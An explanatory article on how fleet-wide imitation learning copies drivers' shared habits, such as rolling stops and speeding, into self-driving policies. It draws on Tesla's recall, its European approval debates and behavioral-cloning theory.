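# Systematic Local Demonstrator Errors in Fleet-Wide Imitation Learning

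## How a fleet learns from human demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a skill from recordings of people performing it. Developers of self-driving cars and robots use it because the rules for driving through a town or folding a shirt are very hard to write down. In fleet-wide imitation learning, a company pools recordings of many drivers or robot operators, trains one control program on them and installs it on all its machines. A fleet here means a set of machines that supply training data to one program, run that program, or both.

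The people in the recordings make mistakes. Many of these are scattered, and in a large pool of recordings the correct examples mostly outweigh them. But most people also make certain mistakes under the same conditions, such as rolling through a stop sign when the crossing is empty, and training can turn these into the program's normal behaviour. These shared mistakes are systematic local demonstrator errors, and they are hard to remove because a program that has learned them is doing what it was trained to do.

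### From one stop to every vehicle

The trained program is a policy, a function that maps what a machine observes to what it does. A demonstration is a recording of what a person, the demonstrator, observed and did while performing the task.

A driver might brake to walking pace at a four-way stop on a quiet suburban street, see nobody coming and drive on without stopping. The car's cameras film the approach while its computer logs speed, steering and acceleration. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), estimated that 30 seconds of input from a car's seven or eight cameras comes to about two billion tokens, the units a neural network processes. The network has to reduce them to roughly two, the next steering command and the next acceleration.

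Most recordings never leave the car. Elluswamy spoke of 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could store, from which the company extracts a small and varied part. Some clips come from explicit triggers, some from small networks that detect particular scenes, and others from continually comparing the current policy's predictions with what happened. Once the policy predicts a mistake that many drivers share, such as a rolling stop, this comparison flags drivers who stop properly and produces no clips of drivers who roll through, because their behavior matches the prediction.

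The selected clips join a pool that draws on millions of customers' cars, according to Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page. Each recorded instant becomes a training pair of an observation and the driver's action. In the basic method, nobody checks whether the action was correct. Engineers then train the policy on the pool, test it and send it out as a software update. By June 2026, Tesla was shipping its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles, according to Elluswamy's *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). An owner who has never rolled through a stop sign may therefore ride in a car whose policy learned partly from people who do.

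Robots learn in much the same way, except that the demonstrator usually teleoperates the robot, steering it with a joystick or similar device while a computer records each state and action. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, calls this perhaps the most direct form of demonstration.

### The training objective

Behavioral cloning is the plainest way to turn the pool into a policy: supervised training in which the policy predicts the demonstrator's action from the observation. It goes back to ALVINN, a shallow neural network that Dean Pomerleau described in 1989 and that followed a road from camera and laser-range data. The objective is to find the parameters that make the recorded actions, on average, as probable as possible:

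$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log \pi_{\theta}(a_j\mid o_j)$$

Here $o_j$ is the observation at one recorded instant (camera images, speed, planned route) and $a_j$ is what the demonstrator did at that instant. $M$ is the number of such pairs in the pool, so dividing the sum by $M$ gives an average. The policy $\pi$ is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\theta}(a_j\mid o_j)$ is the probability it assigns to the demonstrator's action given the observation. The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute, and it sharply lowers the score when the policy gives the recorded action a low probability. A probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1 for that instant, while 0.01 scores about −4.6. The $\arg\max$ selects $\theta^{*}$, the weights that give the highest average. Training approaches $\theta^{*}$ in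 small steps, adjusting $\theta$ after each batch of pairs.

Policies that output a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, often minimise the squared distance to the demonstrated action instead. This is the same objective if one assumes that demonstrated actions follow a bell curve of fixed width centred on the prediction.

The formula has no term for safety, the law or the purpose of the journey. Behavioral cloning assumes, as Santana puts it, that the expert acts optimally, but the calculation runs the same way when that assumption is false. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best-scoring policy is the one whose probabilities match the proportions in the pool. If seven in ten recorded drivers roll through under a given condition, that policy gives rolling a probability of 0.7, and a policy that always made a full stop would score far worse.

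### When the policy drives itself

A policy that predicts recorded actions well can still drive badly. During training every observation comes from a person's drive, but once the policy is in control, each of its actions affects what it observes next. A slightly late turn puts the car off the line that people take, where the pool holds fewer examples, so the next prediction is a little worse and the car drifts further. Engineers call this compounding error. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, ran into it at Waymo with 30 million examples, about 60 days of continual driving: their purely imitative policy would get stuck behind, or hit, a car parked on a narrow street. Theorists bound the damage with an inequality that *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives in a general form:

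$$J(\pi_{\text{demo}})-J(\hat{\pi})\le C(H)\cdot\epsilon$$

$J$ is expected performance, $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstrators' behaviour, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the learned policy. $\epsilon$ is the policy's average prediction error in situations the demonstrators met, $H$ is the number of steps in the task, and $C(H)$ expresses how fast errors build up. In the classical bound, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) restates, $C(H)$ is quadratic, so the performance loss can be a hundred times as large on a task ten times as long. The problem is less severe for discrete choices than for continuous control, where the loss can grow exponentially with $H$. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this exponential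 growth.

Copying a human mistake is a different failure from compounding error. The left-hand side of the inequality measures how far the policy falls short of its demonstrators. A policy that reproduces their rolling stops exactly does not fall short, so $\epsilon$ can be zero while the car runs the stop sign. The car also doesn't need to drift anywhere unfamiliar, since an empty four-way stop is an ordinary scene in the pool. More demonstrations of the same kind usually reduce $\epsilon$ and the compounding error, but they make the policy copy the mistake more exactly.

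A car may fail to stop at a stop sign because training failed to reproduce the demonstrators' stops or because it reproduced their habit of rolling through, and an observer on the street may not be able to tell which. Bansal and colleagues describe a policy that might never stop at a stop sign even though the people in its recordings did. Its input included the car's own recent motion, and in the recordings the car was already slowing before it stopped, so the network could learn to predict a stop from the slowing instead of from the sign. When the policy was in control, nobody began to brake, so the cue never appeared. The researchers hid the past motion in half of the training examples, which forced the network to rely on other cues. This would not help a policy whose demonstrators rolled through, so when a car fails to stop, an investigator needs to know what people did at that kind of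 junction.

### Three kinds of error at one stop sign

An action is an error only relative to a standard, which can be a rule, an outcome or a judgement. At a four-way stop, for example, the standard might be a complete halt before the line. If 200 drivers each pass that stop five times with no cross traffic, they produce 1,000 demonstrations.

In a handful of the 1,000 demonstrations, the driver makes a mistake for reasons specific to that moment. One driver glances at a child in the back seat and stops a metre too far on, another misjudges a wet road, and a third brakes far too early. These errors are independent, so knowing that one demonstration contains one of them gives no information about the other 999, including the same driver's next pass.

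One of the 200 drivers always stops with the front wheels over the line, here and at other stop signs, out of personal habit. An observer who saw one of that driver's five passes could predict the other four fairly well, but would learn nothing about the remaining 199 drivers.

The 140 drivers slow to walking pace, check both ways and roll on when no car is waiting on the cross street. When a car is waiting at the same junction, nearly all of them stop. A condition, meaning a recognisable kind of situation, triggers the error, and anyone who knows the condition can predict the error in a driver they have never seen. This is a systematic local error, one that many demonstrators make repeatedly under the same condition and seldom elsewhere. Because the error is local, a company that scored these drivers over all their stops, most of them in traffic, might find them careful.

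The categories have no sharp boundaries. Robot operators who learned from the same instructor may share a clumsy grasp that began as one person's habit. A shelf corner that is hard to see through the robot's camera may lead most operators to scrape the gripper along it, even though they are careful everywhere else. An error's category depends on how widely operators share it and how closely it is tied to a particular condition, whatever its cause.

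### What pooling and installation change

The driver who stops over the line supplied five of the 1,000 demonstrations, or 0.5 per cent. If the company recruits 2,000 drivers instead of 200, that share falls to 0.05 per cent, and the policy will very likely stop where most people stop. Independent slips have no more influence, since they err in different directions and no single one recurs often enough to shape the policy. The rolling stop's share stays at 70 per cent however many drivers join, provided that the newcomers drive like the rest, so a larger pool only makes the estimate of that share more precise.

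Diluting one person's habits requires many demonstrators under each condition. A car maker with customers in every state has enough, but a robot laboratory with four operators does not. If one of the four recorded all the night shifts, that person's habits are the only evidence of how to work under artificial light.

Installation then changes how the error is distributed. Before it, seven in ten passes at the imaginary junction were rolling stops, and behaviour varied because different people were driving. Afterwards, every car runs the same parameters, so if the software executes the most probable action, every car makes a rolling stop every time.

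Learned behaviour also carries over to roads where nobody demonstrated it. Elluswamy reported in 2026 that Tesla had no Chinese data when it first shipped its software to China, and he offered the cars' competence there as evidence of generalisation. The evidence is impressive, but the same mechanism also carries over any habit the demonstrators share. The one clear advantage of running the same policy in every car is that correcting it once fixes the whole fleet, whereas a campaign against rolling stops would have to persuade drivers one at a time.

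### What developers now add to imitation

Robots are now seldom trained by behavioral cloning alone. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a common sequence in which imitation supplies an initial policy and reinforcement learning refines it. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives a reward score for the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

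According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driverless taxi company Waymo once relied heavily on high-quality manual driving. Its autonomous mileage now far exceeds the manual data. Waymo trains its policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and a second model, the Critic, flags poor driving in the road logs. The company then generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour, trains on them, tests the result in simulation and releases it after a safety review. Tesla uses its own learned simulator for both reinforcement learning and testing. The chip maker NVIDIA describes a similar sequence in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), whose driving model goes through supervised training and then reinforcement learning.

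Robot laboratories have moved the same way. The company Physical Intelligence starts from demonstrations, adds interventions (a supervising person's takeovers while the policy is running) and finishes with reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts. Its paper *π\*0.6* (2025) reports that learning from the robot's own experience more than doubled the number of successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues began with human-collected data, then pooled the attempts of 16 two-armed robots to retrain one shared policy, which they sent back to all the robots. The policy averaged a 95 per cent success rate over eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the approach to training fleets of up to 96 robots, without further expert labels for actions.

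As a fleet supplies more of its own data, the human share of the training data shrinks, but that alone does not remove errors learned from people. Physical Intelligence notes that a policy trained to copy its own past behaviour will keep repeating its mistakes, including those it inherited. Whether the added training helps depends on what it rewards. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when an episode ended in success and 0 otherwise, so a shortcut that operators shared and that still finished the job would receive the full reward. A supervisor who rolls through empty junctions in their own driving also has little reason to take over when the car does it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law before the car follows it, a safeguard that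 does not depend on what drivers usually do.

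## Deciding what counts as an error

Someone has to decide that a rolling stop is an error before developers can keep it out of a policy. Developers can draw on four standards: the law, measured harm, the custom of other drivers, and the company's own rules. At the imaginary junction where 140 of 200 drivers roll through when the cross street is empty, the answer depends on which standard they use.

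All 140 are wrong by law, since a stop sign requires a complete stop whether or not anyone is coming. Under a harm standard, a developer would count collisions, injuries or emergency braking, and would call the roll an error only if it led to more of them than a full stop does. A standard based on custom reverses the legal result, because it compares each driver with what most drivers do under the same condition, and the careful driver who stops when nobody is coming is the exception. Behavioral cloning applies this standard by default, because its objective rewards agreement with the pool. The company's own rules can be stricter or looser than the law, and in practice they matter most, because a statute or a crash statistic affects training only once somebody at the company turns it into a label or a reward.

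The choice of standard matters little for independent slips. A driver who stops a metre too far forward because a child in the back seat distracted them has made a mistake by nearly any standard. The choice matters more for systematic local errors, because the more people share one, the more acceptable it is by local custom. Behaviour that the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye calls "common and incorrect" can be incorrect only by a standard other than custom.

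### The rolling stop that Tesla programmed

On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent a software update to a limited group of customers testing Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The update included a "rolling stop" function. Tesla later withdrew the function through its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which lists seven conditions for it. The driver had to have enabled it in the settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), with sufficient visibility and a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into the junction. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If all seven conditions held, the car went through the stop at 0.1 to 5.6 mph. Otherwise it stopped completely.

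The list closely matches what the 140 drivers do, since they also roll only when nobody is waiting. Tesla's engineers had in effect made the custom a company rule, with some added limits.

In January 2022 Tesla met twice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and on 20 January it decided to disable the function. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, all of which Tesla estimated had the defect, and a further over-the-air software update removed it. Tesla knew of no crash, injury or death connected with the function after 15 months of use. According to the filing, entering the junction without a complete stop may make a collision more likely. A harm standard that required actual collisions would have left the rolling stop in place. Recalls under NHTSA's powers have since covered other driving habits, including lane crossings by Zoox robotaxis.

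Engineers wrote this behaviour into the code, so the recall is not evidence that a neural network copied it from people. Evidence of such copying came a year and a half later, from a different generation of the software.

### The full stop that version 12 had to learn

In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and Ashok Elluswamy livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of FSD. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Musk said version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had replaced nearly all of it with networks trained on video from Tesla cars. Version 12 had no line of code instructing the car to stop at a stop sign.

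At one junction the car slowed for the stop sign, drove over the painted line and carried on. Elluswamy said that only 0.5 per cent of people in the data Tesla had analysed stop at stop signs. According to Musk, Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted on it.

If the figure is right, a pool of 1,000 passes contains five full stops, and a policy that matched the pool would stop fully once in 200 visits. Whatever method Tesla used to get full stops therefore had to counteract nearly all of its data. If engineers only gave the five good examples more weight, each would have to count about 1,800 times as much as each of the other passes for the policy to stop fully nine times in ten.

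The 0.5 per cent is Tesla's own figure, and it depends heavily on what counts as stopping. Under the recall filing, 0.1 mph counts as rolling. A roadside observer could not tell that speed from a standstill and would record many more drivers as having stopped. The figure also depends on whether it includes stops in traffic, where a waiting car ahead leaves most drivers little choice. An independent roadside count would have to match Tesla's on both points to be comparable. Without such a count, the remark supports only the conclusion that full stops were rare enough in Tesla's recordings for the company to train for them deliberately.

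One roll on a livestream is also weak evidence of what caused it. The habit may have survived the extra training, or the car may have misjudged the sign. Later tests do show that stop signs stayed difficult. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence it published to support European approval, includes repeated drives on fixed routes in six cities between June and November 2025, with a trained safety driver on board. A test counted as a failure if the safety driver had to take over to keep the car safe or prevent a breach of traffic law. At stop signs the car passed 2,516 of 2,707 tests, or 92.94 per cent, the second-lowest rate among 24 kinds of interaction. The pass rate for intersections in general was 99.22 per cent.

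The 191 failures may include both stops that the car rolled through and signs that it did not detect. Tesla classed none of them as safety-critical, so the same drives produced 191 errors if breaking traffic law counts as an error and none if only serious danger does. Any safety driver who tolerated a slow roll would have recorded a pass, so the true number of incomplete stops could be higher.

### Instructions to annotators

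Company rules also enter training through annotators, who label the recorded clips used for training. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* describes a 2024 Business Insider report based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla workers. Seven of them said that Tesla at times seemed relaxed about traffic rules. Some said they had instructions to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs, which meant not training the system to obey them. Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* (2024) quotes one former worker from the report, who thought the aim was to make the car "drive like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules".

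This is testimony from some of the workers, and the remark about the aim is one person's guess at the company's motive. A single workflow could contain clips from many countries, each with its own road rules, which left room for confusion. Even if the company wanted a strictly legal standard, workers would find it hard to apply.

If the workers' account is accurate, the instructions would do more damage than a few bad demonstrations. A driver's illegal turn would go into the pool as ordinary driving. Engineers who later scored the policy against the same labels would miss the error, because the labels would contain the same exception.

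### Speed limits and the flow of traffic

Speeding is more common than rolling stops, and Tesla has asked regulators to permit some of it. UN Regulation 171 governs driver-assistance systems in Europe. A manufacturer whose technology does not fit the rules can apply for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation if it proves at least an equivalent level of safety. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), two officials of the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, explain in their presentation *ADAS L2 developments* that this route exists for systems such as Tesla's because a single large network that turns camera images into steering and braking sometimes cannot practically be held to specific limits.

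Tesla similarly argues that its software is incompatible with deterministic rules because its network imitates what the company calls high-quality and safe human driving. Its fifth exemption request would let the software raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the detected speed limit.

Tesla supports that request with Study 8. The company took 708 random samples from its European engineering fleet, on city streets and controlled-access roads. In every sample, the software had raised its maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction ahead or behind. Tesla compared the car's speed with the median speed of the surrounding vehicles and that of the fastest. After it excluded samples in which the car or the median traffic was moving at less than 25 km/h, 680 remained. In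 668 of those, or 98 per cent, the car was going no faster than the median. In the other 12, it slightly exceeded the median but not the fastest vehicle.

Study 8 compares the car's speed with that of the traffic around it, not with the legal limit. The car was above the detected limit every time and rarely faster than the median vehicle nearby, so that vehicle must nearly always have been above the detected limit too. Either the software had the limit wrong or most of the drivers were speeding. Tesla favours the first explanation and says that the function corrects wrongly detected limits, but a comparison with the real limit would have settled the matter. The study also can't show how often the cars speed, because Tesla selected only moments when they were above the detected limit. Where just one other vehicle was nearby, it was both the median and the fastest, so keeping to the flow of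 traffic could mean matching the speed of a single speeding driver.

The RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026, initially only for the Netherlands. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, lists two speed functions in the system. With the contextual setting, the car adapts to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. Traficom describes this as a departure from current legislation. With the speed offset, the driver could let the car go up to 50 per cent above the detected limit. The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 3,000 hours of its own testing and concludes that the system meets the requirements, but it does not discuss either function. The RDW stresses elsewhere that the driver remains responsible.

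Some governments accepted that argument. Claims Journal reported that officials in Estonia and Denmark said the driver is responsible under the supervised system. An official quoted in Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) expected Sweden to vote for EU-wide approval only if Tesla removed the speeding functionality. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign organisation, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that member states should reject both speed functions.

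Germany's transport ministry agreed to a smaller margin, accepting speeds of up to 10 per cent over the limit, along with a change of name, according to Herger's *Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD Soon* (2026). In November the RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the maximum offset from 50 to 10 per cent, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). The offset now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

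These changes weaken the claim that a learned system cannot respect a fixed limit. Engineers program the offset as a ceiling, much as they programmed the rolling stop in 2020, and the learned policy chooses a speed below it. They can do this because a top speed is a single number, even though the network's steering may be hard to describe in rules. Traficom notes that on Finnish motorways the system already could not exceed the maximum of 120 km/h.

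In July 2026, the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested the cars against the speed limit rather than the surrounding traffic, driving about 400 kilometres over three days, mostly on streets with low limits. *Tesla FSD zu schnell in Tempo 30* (Schock, 2026) reports that, according to the group, the car exceeded the limit in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h sections, at an average of 44 km/h. A 50 per cent offset would have permitted 45 km/h on such a street, so the result may reflect a setting as much as learned behaviour. It still differs strikingly from Study 8's 98 per cent, but the two results are compatible because a car can keep pace with surrounding traffic while breaking the limit.

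In the United States, FSD offers driving modes with names from Sloth to Mad Max. Reuters interviewed nine former labelers for an investigation published in May 2026. Five said that clips regularly showed speeding and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One said that after Tesla introduced Mad Max, labelers regularly saw cars go 20 to 30 mph over the limit. Another described a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions. Labelers see only the clips assigned to them, so their accounts cannot establish how common the speeding was. But if they are right about its priority, Tesla was in effect setting its standard by how it prioritized engineering work, whatever its written rules were.

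The argument that the driver is responsible fails for a driverless taxi. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that by October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency put the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

### Why crash counts rarely settle the matter

It is hard to choose between law and custom by measuring harm, although that seems like a neutral test. The objection to rolling stops or speeding with the traffic would be much weaker if they caused no extra injuries, but collisions are so rare that showing this would take an enormous amount of driving.

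Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove 993,940 miles in Europe with FSD and had no collision that it attributed to the software. Statisticians have a simple way to find the highest collision rate that such a record leaves plausible. Let $p$ be the chance of a collision in any one mile and $n$ the number of miles. The chance of driving all of them without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence range:

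$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 993,940 miles, the limit is about three collisions per million miles. People driving Teslas themselves in Europe, with active safety features on, had from 0.5 minor collisions per million miles on highways to 1.9 on local roads. The collision-free record is therefore compatible with software that collides more often than people do on every type of road, and also with software that is far safer. The safety drivers could take over at any time, which makes it even harder to tell which is true.

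Far more miles have been driven in North America, where Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD than in its cars under manual control with active safety features. The company acknowledges that it could not adjust these figures for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, any of which may affect when drivers turn the software on. Reuters found a more basic fault in Tesla's public safety claims. The company had compared crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with a national figure that included every crash after which a vehicle needed towing, which inflated the result by a factor of three.

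Even a perfect comparison with human drivers would cover all of the software's behaviour at once. A car that never gets drowsy could have fewer collisions than a person and still speed past schools, and the lower total would hide the harm from speeding. To judge a single habit by its harm, a developer would have to compare drives that differ only in that habit.

### Law against custom

The self-driving-car commentator Brad Templeton (2022), in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, defended the rolling stop. He argued that rolling through a deserted junction is safe, and that the car can stop in 1.1 feet at the speeds involved. He also said that many countries with better safety records than the United States prefer yield signs and roundabouts, where drivers need not stop if the way is clear. He thought the recall set a bad precedent, because every other car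 on sale will drive straight through a stop sign if the driver doesn't brake, and NHTSA had never objected to a cruise control that a driver can set to 100 mph.

The international comparison is a better argument for replacing stop signs than for ignoring them. Everybody expects cars to keep moving at a roundabout, and the bend slows them down, but a pedestrian may step out at a stop sign because the car is supposed to halt. The stopping distance is about right for hard braking alone, but at 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second), a supervising driver who takes a second and a half to react will travel almost four metres before braking. A full stop is most useful when the car's perception fails completely and the driver is not paying attention, and Templeton conceded that the car could hit someone in those circumstances.

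Predictability is a stronger reason to follow custom. A driver who expects the car in front to roll may run into it when it stops completely. According to Traficom, Tesla has told regulators that a car keeping strictly to the speed limit could disrupt traffic when others do not. Both points depend on the habits of other drivers nearby, but Tesla's rolling stop worked only when the software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction. With hardly any drivers there to surprise, the rolling stop had little in its favour except a few seconds saved and a smoother ride.

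Speeding is harder to classify as an error when the surrounding cars are speeding too, because matching their speed does make a car more predictable. But a car has more than twice as much kinetic energy at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h. The people most at risk are outside vehicles, and they benefit less from smooth traffic than the people inside.

An appeal to custom also does not settle who decided to break the law. A commenter on Templeton's post quoted Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, as objecting that the rolling stop took this decision away from drivers but left them liable for the result. Templeton agreed that many users had not known the car could roll. Legislators can instead legalize a custom openly, and several American states now let cyclists roll through stop signs. Green Car Reports knew of no state that let cars do the same.

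Traficom's Jukka Juhola observed that speeding is very common in Finland and may therefore become very common with FSD as well. In a large enough fleet, the habit could also sustain itself. A car that keeps to the limit lowers the average speed around it a little, an effect that is lost if the car matches the median instead. Once median-matching cars make up a large part of the traffic, they are partly matching one another.

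### Writing the standard down

These arguments favour treating the law as the default and custom as a reason to ask publicly for an exception. Article 39 provides a procedure for such requests, and the dispute over the speed offset shows that this procedure can change the product.

The standard must also be precise enough for a computer to apply to a recording. Tesla's recall filing is a good model because it gives a condition (an all-way stop on slow roads with nobody detected nearby) and a threshold (any speed from 0.1 mph upwards). A team could apply this to its recordings and mark as an error every pass under that condition in which the car never stands still. It would need to allow for noise in the speed sensor and specify where the car must stop, since a driver who halts two metres beyond the line has still entered the junction without stopping. For speeding, the team needs the true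 limit. If it relies on the limit the software detected, a misread sign can make a lawful driver appear to be speeding or hide a real offence.

A written standard also helps a company choose whom to copy. Trained operators drove Tesla's cars for nearly two million miles in Europe to record high-quality training examples, which the company calls Golden Manual data. Such operators can be stricter than the public if someone tells them what to be strict about. If their instructions don't mention the empty four-way stop, they will probably drive through it as they normally do.

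## Predicting which errors survive pooling and training

A team with a written standard can count the errors in its recordings before training. The average error rate across the fleet is a poor guide to what the policy will do, because behavioral cloning reproduces the error rate in each condition. An error that is rare on average can be the usual behaviour in the one condition where it occurs.

### Training copies the rate in each condition

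Suppose that drivers slip in 2 per cent of their passes through most junctions. At one junction type, the empty four-way stop, 70 per cent of them roll through, and this type makes up 0.5 per cent of all passes. The average human error rate is then

$$0.995\times 0.02+0.005\times 0.70=0.0234,$$

or 2.3 per cent. If drivers were as careful at the empty stop as elsewhere, it would be 2 per cent. A habit that most drivers share therefore moves the average by only a third of a percentage point.

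With enough data, a policy learns the 70 per cent as faithfully as the 2 per cent. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a guarantee for policies trained on the log-probability objective:

$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat{\pi}},P^{\pi_{\text{demo}}}\right)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$P^{\hat{\pi}}$ and $P^{\pi_{\text{demo}}}$ are the distributions of whole recordings that the learned policy and the demonstrators produce. $D_H^2$, the squared Hellinger distance, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. As $n$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the learned policy's action frequencies approach the demonstrators'. The proof assumes that some candidate policy can match the demonstrators, but not that the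 demonstrators drive well.

The distance covers all passes together, so guaranteeing closeness in a rare condition takes more data. With a million candidates and a 1 per cent chance of failure, about 3,700 single-pass demonstrations guarantee a distance of 0.01 across all passes. The empty stop accounts for only 0.5 per cent of passes, so guaranteeing the same distance there takes 200 times as many demonstrations, about 740,000, which only a large fleet can collect.

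More data also cannot reveal which action was the right one. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model an imperfect demonstrator as a mixture:

$$\pi_{\eta}=(1-\eta)\,\pi^{*}+\eta\,\nu$$

The demonstrator follows the good policy $\pi^{*}$ with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise acts according to an error distribution $\nu$. Behavioral cloning converges to the resulting mixture $\pi_{\eta}$. If $\eta$ and $\nu$ are unknown, the good policy may be impossible to identify. At the empty stop, people roll through in 70 per cent of recorded passes and pause in the other 30 per cent. The data would be the same whether they should stop and often fail to, or should roll and sometimes pause needlessly.

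Sriraman and colleagues prove that a learner can recover $\pi^{*}$ by querying the demonstrator as the policy runs, if $\pi^{*}$ always takes the same action in a given situation and $\eta(1+\rho)<1$. Here $\rho$ caps the share of the error distribution that falls on any single action. The right action has a probability of at least $1-\eta$ and each wrong action gets at most $\eta\rho$ from the errors, so the condition ensures that the right action is the most likely. At the empty stop all the errors are the same, so $\rho=1$ and the left side is 1.4. If the same 70 per cent were spread evenly over ten different mistakes, $\rho$ would be 0.1 and the left side 0.77. The right action would then have 30 per cent of the passes and each mistake only 7 per cent. Whether an error survives therefore depends on how many people err and how far they make the same error.

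### How the policy chooses among learned actions

A trained policy assigns a probability to each action, and engineers must decide how the car uses these probabilities to choose one. The simplest way is to draw an action at random according to the probabilities, which reproduces both human error rates. Engineers can also sharpen the probabilities by raising each one to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is called the temperature, and rescaling them to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy almost always takes the most likely action.

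The table applies these choices to the example. It assumes that the 2 per cent of slips at other junctions are all the same wrong action, which is the hardest case for sharpening to remove.

| | Errors at other junctions | Errors at the empty stop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 2% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Policy sampling at $\tau=1$ | 2% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Policy sampling at $\tau=0.5$ | 0.04% | 84% | 0.5% |
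| Policy taking the most likely action | 0% | 100% | 0.5% |

A company running the last of these policies could truthfully report that its cars err about a fifth as often as its drivers, even though the cars never stop at an empty four-way stop.

Policies trained on squared error behave differently, because the average of the demonstrated actions minimises that error. If 70 per cent of drivers cross the line at 4 mph and 30 per cent stop, the policy crosses at 2.8 mph, a speed that hardly anyone chose. Averaging can also make the policy repeat an error at every stop that only a minority of drivers make. If only one driver in ten rolled through at 4 mph, the policy would cross at 0.4 mph, which is still above the 0.1 mph threshold for rolling in Tesla's recall filing.

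In other tasks, the average of the demonstrated actions is useless as well as unusual. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes demonstrations recorded on a surgical robot, with two distinct ways to grasp a piece of tissue. A policy trained by regression averaged the two and never succeeded. Another policy collapsed to one of them during training and still succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts, because both grasps were valid. A driving policy that collapsed to the more common behaviour at the empty stop, however, would always roll through it.

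Engineers may not know which kind of policy they have. Datres and colleagues argue that ACT, a robot policy that can in principle represent several options, probably represents only one under its default training setting. Standard simulated benchmarks are unlikely to expose the problem. The researchers estimated that the demonstrations in these benchmarks contain between 1.0 and about 1.2 distinct behaviours per situation, and plain regression remained competitive on them.

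### Pooling as a majority vote

When there are two options, taking the most likely action amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. Voting can correct errors or entrench them. Suppose 11 people vote independently and each is wrong with probability $q$. The group is wrong when at least six of them are:

$$P(\text{group wrong})=\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{11-k}$$

For $q=0.3$ this is about 8 per cent, and for $q=0.7$ about 92 per cent. Adding voters moves these figures closer to 0 and 100 per cent respectively. With 101 voters, the group is wrong less than once in 10,000 votes if each voter is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and right about as rarely if each is wrong 70 per cent of the time.

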